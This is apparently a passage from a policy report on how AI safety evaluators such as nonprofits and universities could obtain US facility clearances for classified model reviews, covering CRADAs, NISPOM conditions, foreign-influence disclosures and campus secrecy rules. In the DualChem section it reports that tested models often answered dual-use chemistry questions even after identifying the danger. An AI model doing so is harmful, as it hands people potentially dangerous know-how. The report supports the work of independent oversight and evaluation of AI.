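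A CRADA looks like the best fit for a nonprofit with its own funding. The laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and space, but it can't give its partner money. METR, for example, could pay its own people while the laboratory supplied the government requirement and the classified data. The Defense Department manual lists a CRADA as acceptable evidence for a sponsorship request. The agreement has to involve classified work, because DCSA would have no basis for approving a request under an unclassified CRADA.

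The publication terms matter more than the type of agreement. A reviewer should settle them before signing, while it still has leverage. In particular, it should ask whether it may say publicly that it disagrees with the agency, even if it must keep its reasons secret.

### A facility clearance for a single review

An agency that needs a reviewer for only one classified question can request a limited facility clearance under section 117.9(m) of the NISPOM, but a cleared contractor can't. The clearance covers one narrowly defined contract, agreement or circumstance, and only the requesting agency's classified information.

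Suppose CAISI wants a nonprofit to check a single classified evaluation of a model's hacking ability. Commerce's contracting office would send a sponsorship request to the Defense Department, which decides on facility clearances for Commerce. Besides the usual justification, the office would have to describe a compelling need for the limited clearance, give its reasons for limiting it, and formally acknowledge and accept the risk associated with those reasons.

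CAISSI might write that the nonprofit is unusually good at drawing out models' full abilities, and that the evaluation could miss a danger without that skill. It might limit the clearance to that evaluation because the nonprofit has no other classified work. Someone at the department would then have to accept the risk in writing. A cautious official might prefer to hire a contractor that already has a full clearance, because that requires no such statement.

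The Defense Department could still refuse. If it agreed, it would record exactly what the nonprofit could see. Those limits would apply to all the nonprofit's staff, whatever their citizenship. The department would confirm the clearance only to Commerce, so the nonprofit couldn't use it to start work for the NSA, and would end it when the nonprofit no longer needed access for that evaluation.

A limited clearance isn't a shortcut through the vetting. The organisation must meet all the other requirements for a facility clearance, including those for its managers. The benefit is that the agency can ask for something small, which may be easier to defend than opening its classified work to an unfamiliar nonprofit. (The NISPOM has a different limited clearance for organisations under foreign influence, with its own rules.)

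### Which agencies might want a reviewer

**The NSA** has the information that many reviewers would most like to see, but it may have the least reason to share it, because it has its own hacking specialists and plenty of cleared contractors. A reviewer's best argument is probably that testing AI models is a separate skill from hacking. Testers who give a model poor tools or instructions can wrongly conclude that it is harmless, and the NSA could then leave a dangerous model off its list. An evaluator could support this argument by demonstrating the problem in an unclassified test.

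CAISI is the closest match, because its job is to evaluate AI models and some of its testing is classified. But it has little money and, as of November, had no permanent leader, so it is in a weak position to take on an unusual partner. Under a CRADA, it would at least not have to pay the reviewer.

**The Energy Department** has a strong reason to want help with nuclear risks. Its specialists can tell whether a model's answer about a weapon is right, but they may know less about how to get the model to give that answer. The department can also decide on facility clearances itself, without the Defense Department. However, its national laboratories already have cleared scientists and AI researchers, so an outside group would have to show what it could add.

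**The Defense Department** has the most ways to bring in outsiders, and it has its own reasons to test the models it uses. Before it puts a model on a classified network, it needs to know whether the model will follow orders, leak information or fail under attack. A reviewer could reasonably help with that, but the review would cover only one military use of the model, and the findings might be of little use in judging the risks to everyone else.

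This doesn't show that any of these agencies currently wants to sponsor a nonprofit evaluator, but a reviewer can still approach them with an unsolicited proposal. Under the Department of the Air Force edition of the manual, an agency can't classify the proposal unless it contains classified information the author had already received or the government acquires a proprietary interest in it. A group with no access to classified information can therefore describe its methods in detail and send the same proposal to several agencies.

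### Official doubts about the evaluators

A willing programme manager may still have to defend the choice of evaluator to superiors. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, published by Axios in September, that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the leading AI companies. Critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to those companies and to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and has long worried about AI risk.

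The report gave the example of one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. It also cited an Anthropic employee who had recently moved to METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the field has always been small and that former company staff are well suited to the work.

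METR's reply deals with money and the timing of one appointment, but it doesn't remove the broader worry that evaluators and developers share friends, colleagues and assumptions. METR's critics may be more worried now that it has staff in Anthropic's offices. But an evaluator with no connection to the developers would probably know less about their models, so officials who want both expertise and independence may not find a group with enough of each.

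These doubts wouldn't necessarily stop METR from meeting the conditions for a facility clearance. Closeness to an American company isn't foreign influence, and belonging to a movement isn't on the NISPOM's list of disqualifications, although the security agency can refuse an organisation it considers an unacceptable risk. The doubts matter more before the process starts, because an agency doesn't have to sponsor anyone. If it never files a request, DCSA makes no decision that METR could challenge.

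Curi reported that the White House also prefers the industry to find ways to police itself. This gives agencies little encouragement to bring in safety nonprofits. Agencies that want outside help can hire a defence contractor such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for its clients.

Scale AI, a company that builds tests and evaluation systems for businesses and governments, has managed to work with CAISSI under a CRADA announced in February 2025. The first benchmark from the agreement, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale had asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. DualChem has 600 questions on chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Scale tested roughly 30 models, which generally got about half of the questions right,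 and the best got about 67%. Models often answered questions even when they had identified the possible danger.

The work that FedScoop describes appears to have been unclassified. Experts chose the questions, people with doctorate-level knowledge reviewed them, and Scale released the results. So the partnership is not evidence that CAISI will sponsor an outside organisation for a clearance. It shows that an outside group can work with the centre on a national security subject and publish the results, even while the centre's own evaluations are on hold.

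A nonprofit could start the same way, with an unclassified CRADA and a question the government has chosen. If the work later involved classified material, the centre would already know the group, and they could add a classified task to the agreement. The centre would then have a specific need to cite in a sponsorship request.

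## Taking a nonprofit through a facility clearance

Once DCSA accepts a sponsor's request, the nonprofit has to show that it is fit to receive classified information. Section 117.9(c) of the NISPOM, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets nine conditions that it must meet to get and keep a facility clearance. None of them mentions profit, size or income. If a nonprofit has trouble meeting them, the cause will probably be its leaders or its foreign ties.

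### The nine conditions

1. The organisation must need classified information for a legitimate US or foreign government requirement, and its access must be consistent with national security interests. The sponsor's request should establish the need.
2. It must exist under the laws of the United States, a state, a territory or a recognised tribe. An incorporated American charity meets this easily. A project that operates under another charity's legal umbrella probably doesn't, because it isn't an organisation in its own right.
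3. It must be located in the United States or its territories. This is also easy, unless the charity is based abroad.
4. It must have a record of integrity and lawful conduct in its business dealings. A charity with clean accounts and no history of fraud should have no difficulty.
5. Its senior management official, facility security officer and insider threat official must be eligible for classified information, and the government must not have barred them from its contracts. This is often hard for a small group, which can't easily replace a director who doesn't qualify.
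6. It must not be under so much foreign ownership, control or influence that clearing it would be inconsistent with the national interest. Many charities with international donors or boards will have some explaining to do.
7. It must have enough cleared employees to run its security programme. A charity of 40 people can probably manage this, but a charity of six may find that security takes up much of one person's job.
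8. It must not pose an unacceptable risk to national security. The security agency judges this, and the rule gives no test, so the result is hard to predict.
9. It must meet any other requirements that the security agency or the law sets for access. These depend on the information involved.

### Registration and paperwork

The nonprofit needs a CAGE code, which identifies it in government records, and an account in DCSA's online system. It should also choose its security officer early, because the deadlines are short.

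Like the radar firm, the nonprofit has 20 days from DCSA's welcome email to submit its documents and 45 days to complete its managers' submissions. It should no longer count on an extra 14 days for fingerprints, which are now also due by day 45, according to DCSA's current web page as quoted in a recruiter's guide, *Getting a Facility Clearance*. Weekends and holidays count towards both deadlines. If the email arrived on Monday 1 March 2027, the documents would be due on Saturday 20 March and the managers' submissions on Wednesday 14 April.

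The 2020 edition of the DCSA handbook lists the documents that each type of organisation must provide. It has entries for corporations, partnerships and universities but none for charities. An incorporated charity most resembles a privately held corporation, which must send its articles of incorporation, by-laws, business licence, stock ledger, recent board minutes and details of recent changes to its structure. A charity has no stock, and it should say so in its submission so that the missing ledger doesn't look like a mistake.

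The package also includes DD Form 441, the security agreement between the organisation and the government, and Standard Form 328, which discloses foreign ties. Form 328 is likely to take a charity much longer.

Software may help with the first attempt. ClearanceJobs reported in April 2026 that the test version of TurboFCL, a tool for preparing clearance packages, was opening to any organisation seeking a facility clearance. Companies in DARPA's BRIDGES pilot had used it first. Its developers planned to keep testing it through the end of 2026 and then sell it.

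DCSA assigns a representative to review the package and hold an orientation meeting at the nonprofit's office. The representative looks at proof of the key managers' citizenship and discusses how the organisation will protect information and detect insider threats. DCSA can't issue even an interim clearance until after this meeting.

### The managers and the board

In a nonprofit, the senior management official will usually be the executive director. A small nonprofit may need only two people for the three roles if one employee is both security officer and insider threat official. Both people must be cleared to the organisation's level.

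All three officials must be US citizens, barring exceptional circumstances. This could rule out a nonprofit whose founder and director is Canadian, even if the rest of its staff are American. It could hire an American director, but she couldn't be a figurehead, because the senior management official must be accountable for how the organisation runs. An American director could also refuse the investigation. DCSA can't force her to take part, but it won't clear the nonprofit while she stays in the post.

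Every member of a charity's board could also count as key management personnel, because section 117.7(c) extends the term to anyone with direct or indirect authority to influence or decide how the organisation is managed or how it performs classified work. The security agency can require each member to get a clearance or let the board formally exclude them from classified information. The same applies to university boards, which often have many more members.

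According to its handbook, DCSA expects a private corporation's chair to hold a clearance, along with any vice-chair who may have to stand in. If DCSA treated a charity the same way, its chair would need one too, and the board could exclude its other members from access to classified information.

To exclude someone, the board adopts a resolution in wording set by the rule and sends DCSA a copy. The resolution states that the person won't need or have access to any classified information given to the organisation, and that their position wouldn't let them adversely affect its policies or practices in performing classified contracts. The second statement is awkward for a charity because its board is supposed to control policy. The board could delegate decisions about classified work to the executive director and a cleared chair, and keep control of the overall budget and the charity's purpose.

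Exclusion also weakens the board's oversight. Suppose the executive director tells an agency in a classified report that a model is safe, and two testers complain that she softened their findings. The excluded board members can't read the report to see who is right. They can ask the chair to investigate, but the chair can tell them only the unclassified part of the answer. A nonprofit that relies on its board to protect its independence might want DCSA to clear a second member, but it would have to explain why that member needed access.

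### Foreign influence without shareholders

Under section 117.11(a), an organisation can come under foreign ownership, control or influence if a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide matters affecting its management or operations. The power must be one that could lead to unauthorised access to classified information or harm the performance of a classified contract. A foreign interest can have this power through a contract or influence over who joins the board, even if it owns no shares.

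The Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025) is the current version of Standard Form 328. It contains nine yes-or-no questions, and any "yes" must be supported with documents. An official of the organisation must sign the form in front of a witness. An organisation that leaves out or misrepresents something can lose its clearance, and knowingly making a false statement to the government is a crime.

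For many charities, the form's questions about donors matter most. They ask whether the organisation received 5% or more of its income from any single foreign person in its last fiscal year, or 15% or more from foreign persons in total. "Foreign person" includes organisations and any entity that a foreign person controls or could control, so a foundation registered in Delaware could count as foreign if a foreign billionaire controls it. A charity that accepts anonymous gifts may not know how to answer, although the form asks only for reasonable efforts, not enquiries to everyone the charity deals with.

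A foreign grant of any size also counts as an arrangement with a foreign person, as do research partnerships, service contracts, staff exchanges and visa sponsorships. An AI evaluator that tests models for a European company, hosts a visiting fellow from Japan and sponsors a visa for an Indian engineer would have three arrangements to disclose. An organisation with many minor arrangements can summarise them by country, provided they are unrelated to defence or nuclear matters and bring in less than 5% of its income. It must still identify every foreign supplier that helps it carry out government work. Nonprofits must also give the number and percentage of foreign members or participants from each country, and describe any special rights that foreign persons have.

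Overseas affiliates can affect several answers on the form. If the American charity owns at least 10% of a foreign body, it must disclose this and identify any managers they share. A sister charity in London might have no ownership link but run the American charity's payroll or computer network. The American charity must also give full details of any foreign provider of such services, because this work can give someone abroad practical influence over the organisation or access to its systems.

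The questions about managers cover the entire board as well as the senior staff. The organisation must report any board members who are foreign or who work for, advise or represent a foreign person. An American professor on the board who advises an allied government's AI institute would therefore need to complete a separate disclosure statement describing her duties there, the share of her time they take and how often she visits.

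Some donors and clients may not want the government to have these details. If the charity submits the form in confidence and marks it accordingly, the government will use any applicable exemptions to withhold it if someone requests it under the Freedom of Information Act. DCSA will still see the details, so a charity that has promised a donor complete anonymity may have to ask the donor to release it from that promise.

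Answering "yes" doesn't disqualify an organisation. DCSA judges the risk from all the foreign ties together. It considers the sensitivity of the information, the organisation's record of obeying the law, the foreign country's history of spying on the United States and any security agreements between the two countries. A small grant from a foundation controlled by a hostile state would probably worry DCSA more than a larger one from a private donor in an allied country.

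### One charity's answers

This example uses an invented charity with 40 staff that tests how well AI models can hack. Its income last year was $8 million, of which $1.2 million (15%) came from a private foundation in London and the rest from American donors. One of its seven board members teaches at a British university and is a British citizen without American citizenship. The chair, the executive director and the head of operations are American. An agency has sponsored the charity for a facility clearance so that five of its testers can examine hacking tests classified Secret at the agency's offices.

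| Question, in short | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does a foreign person own 5% or more of the organisation? | No | The charity has no owners |
| 2. Does the organisation own 10% or more of a foreign interest? | No | It has no overseas affiliate |
| 3. Are any board members or managers foreign? | Yes | The British board member |
| 4. Can a foreign person control appointments or decisions? | No | The grant gives the foundation no such power |
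| 5. Are there foreign contracts, grants or other arrangements? | Yes | The grant and visa sponsorship for three staff |
| 6. Are there debts or obligations to foreign persons? | No | The charity has no debts, and the foundation can't reclaim its money |
| 7a. Did one foreign person provide 5% or more of income? | Yes | The foundation provided 15% |
| 7b. Did foreign persons together provide 15% or more? | Yes | The foundation's grant alone reaches 15% |
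| 8. Do any managers have foreign positions? | Yes | The British member's university job |
| 9. Is there any other sign of foreign control or influence? | No | The charity knows of none |

The charity has to explain these answers, but they don't look like foreign control. The British member has one of the board's seven votes, and the foundation has none. DCSA might still ask what would happen if the foundation threatened to withdraw its money, or if few people came to a board meeting. With a quorum of four, three votes could carry a decision, including the British member's.

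Section 117.11(d)(1) lists remedies for foreign influence that doesn't come from ownership. An organisation can reduce or diversify its foreign income, change or end agreements, or resolve problem debts. It can also show that it is financially viable without foreign money, separate the unit that does classified work, give board members specific oversight duties, set up a security committee or pass special resolutions. DCSA can accept a combination of these or another measure that works.

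To answer "no" to question 7a, this charity would have to bring the foundation's share of its income below 5%. If American donors made up the difference, the foundation could give just under $400,000, a third of its present grant. If they didn't, the charity's total income would fall too, and the limit would be about $358,000. To keep the full $1.2 million, the charity would have to raise its total income to more than $24 million. The form asks about the last fiscal year, so the answer might not change for many months. The thresholds only determine what the charity must disclose, so there is little point in giving up most of the grant to change the answer.

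Showing that the charity could survive without the foundation would be cheaper. Suppose the charity spends $7.6 million a year and has $4 million in reserve. Without the grant, its income would be $6.8 million, and its reserve could cover the $800,000 annual deficit for five years. That would be good evidence that the foundation couldn't force the charity to do anything by threatening to stop paying.

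Separation would also be fairly easy, because the five testers will see classified material only at the agency. The charity could give them their own manager, who would report to the executive director. It could tell the foundation only what the agency has approved for publication about their work. The board could exclude the British member from classified information and make the chair responsible for overseeing the contract. With these measures, DCSA would probably be able to clear the charity, although it could ask for more.

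Small changes to the facts could make the case much harder. If the British member were the chair, she would probably have to give up that role, because non-citizens can't ordinarily get a personnel clearance. If the foundation could appoint a board member or veto research projects, the charity would also have to answer "yes" to question 4, and DCSA would probably want it to renegotiate the grant.

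The charity could also set up a subsidiary with an all-American board and no foreign grants of its own. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* notes that some organisations create subsidiaries only for US government business. But the form defines an organisation to include its parents and subsidiaries, so the subsidiary would still have to disclose the London grant. DCSA would process the two bodies separately and decide whether the parent also needed a clearance or could be excluded. For five testers working at an agency, a second board and another set of accounts would probably be more trouble than they were worth.

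If DCSA found the charity to be under foreign influence, it couldn't clear the charity until satisfactory measures against that influence were in place, though the charity could appeal against the finding. In exceptional circumstances, section 117.11(e) allows a limited facility clearance for an organisation that can't or won't adopt the measures, but a charity that merely found them inconvenient would be unwise to rely on this. The contracting agency must state that the access is essential to the work, and there must normally be an industrial security agreement with the foreign country concerned.

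### Interim and final clearance

DCSA has complete discretion over whether to issue an interim clearance, and an organisation that has one still cannot access some information. Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, for example, requires a final Secret clearance or an interim Top Secret clearance held by someone who already has final Secret eligibility. An interim Secret clearance would therefore not be enough for a nonprofit that wanted to check a model's answers about warhead design.

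An interim clearance can also end suddenly. If the government withdraws the executive director's temporary eligibility, the nonprofit must remove her from her post or lose its interim clearance. She can't appeal the withdrawal.

Before DCSA can issue the final facility clearance, it must wait for the managers' final clearances and deal with any relevant changes the nonprofit has reported. A new executive director would count as a relevant change, and a new address or a large foreign grant could too. Nonprofits should avoid reorganising while DCSA is processing their clearance, if they can.

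### Keeping the clearance

The security officer must complete the required training within six months of appointment. Under the 2020 handbook, a DCSA representative contacts the nonprofit about 120 days after the clearance is issued to check whether the security programme is working. After that, the nonprofit must inspect its own programme at least once a year and write a formal report. The executive director then certifies to the security agency that the inspection took place, that the other key managers know the results and that the organisation has corrected any problems.

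Cleared staff need insider threat training every year. Anyone who writes new documents based on classified sources must also be trained in classification at least every two years, and the nonprofit must suspend their authority to write such documents if they miss the training. The nonprofit must report changes in its key managers or foreign ties, suspicious approaches to cleared staff, and any loss of classified information. It must also report anything it learns that casts doubt on a cleared employee's character or ability to keep secrets, even if the employee has left. Reporting an employee could be uncomfortable in a small charity where the security officer is their friend.

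A new foreign grant could require a nonprofit to update its Standard Form 328. At a March 2026 meeting, industry representatives told officials that the 30-day limit for reporting significant changes in foreign influence was too short. The Information Security Oversight Office's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) record their request to email DCSA first and take more time to gather the details. A nonprofit that often receives foreign money should have someone check each grant against the form before accepting it.

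DCSA also carries out its own security reviews, sometimes without notice, and can examine any area or container the organisation controls. An evaluator that keeps an AI developer's confidential material in the same office should discuss these reviews with the developer before taking on classified work, and preferably keep the two kinds of work apart. If DCSA finds serious problems, it can revoke the clearance or invalidate it. Invalidation stops the nonprofit from bidding for or receiving new classified contracts.

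Most of the running cost for a nonprofit without classified storage is likely to be staff time. Industry has tried to reduce some of this time, and according to the March minutes, DCSA has approved a one-hour insider threat course as an alternative to its own five-hour one. But training is a small part of the job, and the security officer still has to keep records, answer DCSA's questions and watch for changes that need reporting.

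### The evidence on delay

DCSA says publicly that it "is unable to provide a timeline due to many variables", as quoted in *Getting a Facility Clearance*. DARPA estimates four to six months for a Secret facility clearance. That is a reasonable starting point for an organisation with simple affairs, but foreign ties can make the process take much longer.

About 1,200 companies a year are found eligible through the process, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOD Tightens Oversight on Foreign Investments, Helps Contractors* (2025). DCSA's specialist gave the same figure in 2019, so these figures give no sign that the system admits many more newcomers than it did then. They also don't measure how long any company waited.

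MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025) provides the best recent evidence about the obstacles. Between July and November 2025, researchers used interviews, questionnaires and focus groups to ask about the security rules for defence work. They looked for recurring problems and tried to measure the time, money and labour involved. They then checked the problems and proposed solutions against existing laws, regulations and oversight reports.

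MITRE collected data from 105 organisations: 65 defence contractors, five nontraditional contractors, 21 firms that provide security services and 14 industry councils or consortia. It says that it drew on the experiences of 6,734 companies, but that number includes all the companies that the service firms and councils represent. Twelve of the 65 contractors were academic institutions, and the sample has no separate category for charities. The study is therefore good evidence of what people in the industry find difficult, but weaker evidence of how often a small nonprofit would have the same difficulties.

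Participants said that reviewing and mitigating foreign influence commonly took 40 weeks or more. If the invented charity received its welcome email on 1 March 2027 and spent 40 weeks on this stage, it would finish in early December. It might finish sooner, because its case is simpler than that of a company with a foreign parent. Participants also said that completing and maintaining Standard Form 328 took months of effort. The estimate on the form is an average of 100 minutes per response. Both could be true if the estimate includes many organisations with few foreign ties, but a charity with an international donor list should plan for weeks.

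The industry representatives at the March meeting blamed the breadth of the question about foreign agreements. They said companies spent months collecting details of commercial arrangements that were irrelevant to security, and they asked DCSA to narrow the question.

MITRE found that the law was seldom the main problem. Participants complained more about how officials interpreted the rules and sequenced the steps. They described a "checklist mentality" at DCSA, confusing terms and online records that locked while the agency processed a change. The government could fix much of this without waiting for Congress, which is encouraging for nonprofits.

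The study made 155 recommendations. Under them, DCSA would check Standard Form 328 for errors automatically, let organisations track their applications and act more like a service than a gatekeeper. Officials would replace the term "facility clearance", which makes newcomers think of a building, with separate terms for an organisation's eligibility and its access. MITRE also wanted clearer guidance on which foreign changes are important enough to report and a study of whether the present measures against foreign influence are worth their cost. Automatic error checks would probably help a nonprofit soonest, since it may have to restart a stage if its package is rejected.

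Some of this work has begun. DCSA said in March 2026 that a new facility clearance handbook was in draft, intended to reduce the number of rejected sponsorship packages from newcomers. A Defense Department official said the department would deal with MITRE's recommendations together with those from a forthcoming audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress.

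That audit, GAO's *Industrial Security* (April 2026), covers how DCSA oversees organisations that already have clearances, so it doesn't measure how long new clearances take. DCSA had more than 470 people working on industrial security in the 2025 fiscal year and spent over $160 million. It carried out more than 4,600 security reviews and recorded 815 violations and over 1,000 unresolved weaknesses. DCSA supervises an estimated 90 to 95% of the government's classified contracts, so it doesn't have much time to guide an inexperienced charity.

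The National Access Elsewhere Security Oversight Center, which DCSA began setting up in 2019, oversees organisations whose staff see classified material only at other sites. GAO's findings about the centre are especially relevant to small nonprofits like the invented charity, which would probably come under its oversight. GAO held 12 focus groups with 80 of DCSA's regional staff, and people in every group said that the centre had too few employees and that industry was dissatisfied with it. The centre was meant to reduce these staff members' workload, so they may have judged it harshly, but DCSA itself had not fully assessed the centre's performance or staffing needs.

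The Defense Department agreed with GAO's four recommendations, which include assessing the centre, giving regional staff better tools for analysing risk and consulting users while DCSA replaces its online system. Until those changes take effect, a nonprofit with no experienced security officer would benefit from finding one to advise it before the welcome email arrives.

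## Why universities find facility clearances harder

A university that wants a facility clearance must meet the same nine conditions as a charity, and more than a hundred universities have done so. But the clearance usually covers the whole institution, so one professor's project can require action by the president, the trustees and the lawyers. Many universities also have rules against classified research. Most AI researchers at universities with a clearance don't benefit from it.

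### How many universities are cleared

In the 2017 fiscal year, the Defense Department paid for research at 455 American universities. DCSA (2020) reported in its magazine that 130 of them held facility clearances. This appears to be the only official count, and it leaves out any cleared university that had no defence money. The 130 received 81% of the department's spending on university engineering research, so they probably include most of the big defence research universities. DCSA (2025) reported about 13,000 cleared contractor facilities in the 2024 fiscal year, which would make universities roughly 1% of the total.

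A university's clearance doesn't help a professor who has no classified task of her own. A colleague's radar contract, for example, wouldn't help a computer scientist get access to the NSA's AI benchmark. A university may also have few classified tasks. In 2015, the University of Kansas had one classified contract, for sensing technologies such as radar and sonar, and Kansas State University had three, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Board of Regents resolutions allow continuation of top-secret research at KU, K-State*.

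If an agency did want her help, she would be better placed than a reviewer at a nonprofit, because the agency could skip the months of sponsoring and vetting a new organisation. Kansas State's president gave a similar reason for keeping its clearance, telling the regents, who govern both universities, that Kansas State could compete for classified projects and was already equipped to manage any it won.

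### Excluding the trustees by name

A university's trustees, like a charity's board members, must either hold clearances or be formally excluded from access to classified information. Few universities want to put a dozen part-time trustees through background investigations for a research contract, so their boards usually pass a resolution excluding them.

Virginia Tech first received its clearance in 1960. Its *Resolution for Exclusion of Certain Officers/Directors*, which went before the board on 14 April 2026, makes a group of cleared managers responsible for classified contracts. The group has eight posts, including the president, the university's lawyer and three research officials. Six people fill them, because the president is also the chief contracting officer and one employee is both security officer and insider threat official. The resolution excludes 13 board members, the provost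 and the chief operating officer from access to classified information.

The list begins with the rector, who chairs the board. The University of Florida's *Facility Security Clearance; Exclusion of Certain Directors and Officers* (2022) also excludes the chair, even though its preamble notes that defence rules require the chair to qualify for a clearance. A charity whose chair can't get a clearance could cite these two resolutions, but DCSA may be more willing to allow this exclusion at a large public university.

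The University of Illinois included one trustee among the officials to be cleared. In 2010, only one research centre on its Chicago campus needed a clearance. The university's *Approve Resolution for Security Clearance Exclusion for Board of Trustees and Officers* (2010) named the chief financial officer and a trustee, Timothy Koritz, as the senior management officials. By its *Approve Resolution for Security Clearance Exclusion of Trustees and Officers* (2013), the list had grown to the president, two vice presidents, the chancellors of two campuses and a trustee. Clearing a trustee preserves some of the oversight that a board loses when it excludes all its members from clearance.

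A resolution that names people goes out of date when they leave. A trustee who joins later is neither cleared nor excluded, so the university has to update the resolution. A lawyer for the Kansas regents said that both universities' resolutions needed updating whenever the board or the university's staff changed. Replacing a cleared manager takes longer than replacing an excluded trustee. When the University of Kansas added its new vice chancellor for research to the cleared group, the process took weeks and involved a 127-page questionnaire.

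Some boards avoid voting on every change. In 2013, the Illinois board let its secretary and the chief financial officer certify later changes on its behalf. Virginia Tech's resolution lets the cleared managers deal with additional officials unless the security agency insists on a board vote.

The president's own duties may be a bigger obstacle. In *How to Become a Cleared Facility* (2022), Millsaps, Fields and Allen, two of whom worked for universities and one for DCSA, advised university export control officers on whether to seek a clearance. They expected the president to be the senior management official, who must go through an investigation, report foreign travel and contacts, and know the classified programme in detail. University presidents often travel abroad to meet donors and partner institutions, so a president might reasonably ask whether one AI project is worth the trouble.

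The form on foreign influence is also harder for a university to complete, because it covers the whole organisation. A large university could have to account for thousands of foreign partnerships, exchanges and visa sponsorships, nearly all in departments unrelated to the classified project.

### Reading classified material somewhere else

A university can get a "non-possessing" facility clearance, which lets its cleared staff see classified material at a government site or another cleared organisation but not keep any on campus. The University of Illinois sought one in 2010 so its researchers could work at government installations. Its 2013 resolution also provided for access at cleared contractors' premises and at the university's research park.

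A university saves a good deal of money by keeping classified material off campus. Millsaps and colleagues warned that holding it on campus requires safes and secure rooms, often set aside for a single project because two classified projects may have trouble sharing a room. If the university wants classified computers, it also needs a qualified security manager for them and a deputy. The government doesn't charge for processing a clearance, but the university has to pay for the facilities and staff, and the research may not bring in enough to cover them.

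A university still has to go through all the vetting to get a non-possessing clearance, and the arrangement is inconvenient for the researcher. For example, a professor checking a set of classified hacking tests at an agency two hours from her campus has to run them on the agency's computers and leave her classified notes there. If she realises on the way home that one of the tests is flawed, she can't email her colleagues a description of it. This is tolerable for a review that takes a few days, but she would want a secure place to work near campus for one that needs months of trial and error.

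Universities may soon be able to rent secure facilities for classified work. Congress has set up a pilot programme in which small defence contractors and universities can do Secret and Top Secret work on a commercial provider's systems, according to the March 2026 minutes from the Information Security Oversight Office. A university would avoid the cost of building its own secure rooms, but it would still have to go through vetting.

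### Openness, theses and foreign students

Universities' reluctance stems partly from a federal policy favouring open research, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *President Orders Less Secrecy on Government Research Data* reported that he wanted the results of government-funded research to be unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and that agencies would have to follow the classification rules to limit access. In effect, agencies should classify fundamental research they think is too sensitive to publish and leave the rest unrestricted.

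COGR, an association of research universities, reported in September 2025 that the Defense Department had reaffirmed the policy in new guidance. Fundamental research means basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results the researchers intend to publish and share widely. The department presumes that all the basic research it funds, and the applied research it funds on university campuses, is fundamental unless the work requires controls. A professor who tests AI models under an ordinary defence research grant can cite this guidance if an official asks for the right to approve her paper.

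NSDD-189 gives universities a good reason to avoid classified research, though it doesn't forbid it. Fundamental research is exempt from many export controls, so foreign students can take part without a licence. A project that accepts limits on publication can lose the exemption. In 2022, 45% of the members of the Association of University Export Control Officers came from institutions that did only fundamental research, according to Millsaps and colleagues. An AI professor at one of these who sought a clearance would also be asking the institution to go beyond fundamental research.

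Doctoral students are another difficulty, because they need to publish to graduate and find jobs. George Washington University's *Classified Research Policy* rules out any thesis or other student work for credit that would require a clearance. Florida International University permits classified research but says no thesis should be based exclusively on it. Under the University of New Mexico's *Classified Research Policy*, staff and students can do classified research only at a government agency's site, and they can't use classified data in a thesis, a publication or a course. These rules partly protect students, since one who spent two years on a classified evaluation of AI models might have no work she could show her examiners.

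Nationality is another obstacle, because universities generally admit students without regard to citizenship, while a personnel clearance ordinarily requires US citizenship. A professor whose AI group includes students from India, China and Canada would have to leave them out of the classified part of a review. Stanford University's *Export Controls and Stanford's Openness in Research Policy* addresses a milder version of the problem. The university refuses export-controlled information for fundamental research if the restrictions would disadvantage a foreign member of the group.

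University policies on classified research vary widely. Brown University prohibits it. Syracuse University's *Classified or Proprietary Research* bars projects that restrict publication, whether to protect government or company secrets. That could also affect an AI reviewer with no interest in government secrets, since a developer may want control over what she publishes. The University of California has no systemwide ban and leaves most details to its campuses.

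The University System of New Hampshire's *Classified Work* lets researchers use classified information in joint projects if the information stays off campus, and makes them responsible for obtaining the clearances. To get a clearance, a researcher would still have to find a sponsor.

The University of Minnesota treats restricted projects as violations of its openness policy unless they serve a compelling public interest. In July 2025 it introduced a three-tier system to speed up reviews of proposed exceptions, the Minnesota Daily reported. An independent check on a dangerous AI model could reasonably be said to serve the public interest, although the university might disagree.

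Reluctance on campus can stop a project even when no formal rule does. The article in DCSA's magazine, written to help the agency's inspectors understand universities, described administrators worn out by overlapping federal audits and faculty who saw classified research as a threat to academic freedom and tenure. It advised inspectors to read the campus news and not to visit the university's president unannounced.

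### Two universities that disagree

Stanford's faculty senate decided in 1969 that "no program of research that requires secrecy" should take place at the university. Under Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), last revised in 2016, research counts as secret in any of three cases:

- The university can't publish all of the documents that set up the project.
- The sponsor is likely to hold back results for more than 90 days.
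- The work depends so heavily on confidential data that a group member who couldn't see the data would be unable to take a full part.

When deciding on appointments and promotions, Stanford also disregards work that its whole advisory board can't examine. A young professor there could spend a year on an excellent classified review and get no credit for it toward promotion.

A narrow exception lets one of several investigators use information under national security controls if it is peripheral to the project, the others can do all the intellectually significant work without it, and the results stay open. A Stanford group testing how well models can hack might be able to send one cleared member to a classified briefing on recent attacks. The group couldn't review the NSA's threshold for covered frontier models, because the classified information would be the whole subject of the review.

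Purdue University allows classified work but controls it closely. Its *Classified Information* (2025) forbids staff and students to engage in classified activities "without prior approval from the Purdue Security Office". They must consult the office before they start negotiating with an agency. They also can't use the university's classified facilities for consulting or a second job without written permission, so a Purdue professor helping METR with a classified review couldn't assume she could do it in Purdue's secure rooms.

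Another Purdue rule would matter more to a reviewer who wanted to inform the public. Everyone needs written authorisation from the security office and, in some cases, the agency before publicly confirming or implying that Purdue is involved in a classified contract. A professor who planned to tell the public that she had examined a model for the government would need to settle this before starting the work.

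The best argument for Stanford's approach is that other people can check open research. Sceptics can repeat a reviewer's published tests, but the public has to take her word for it if she can say only that she has seen secret evidence and is satisfied. Openness also means that a student's role in a project depends on her ability, not her citizenship.

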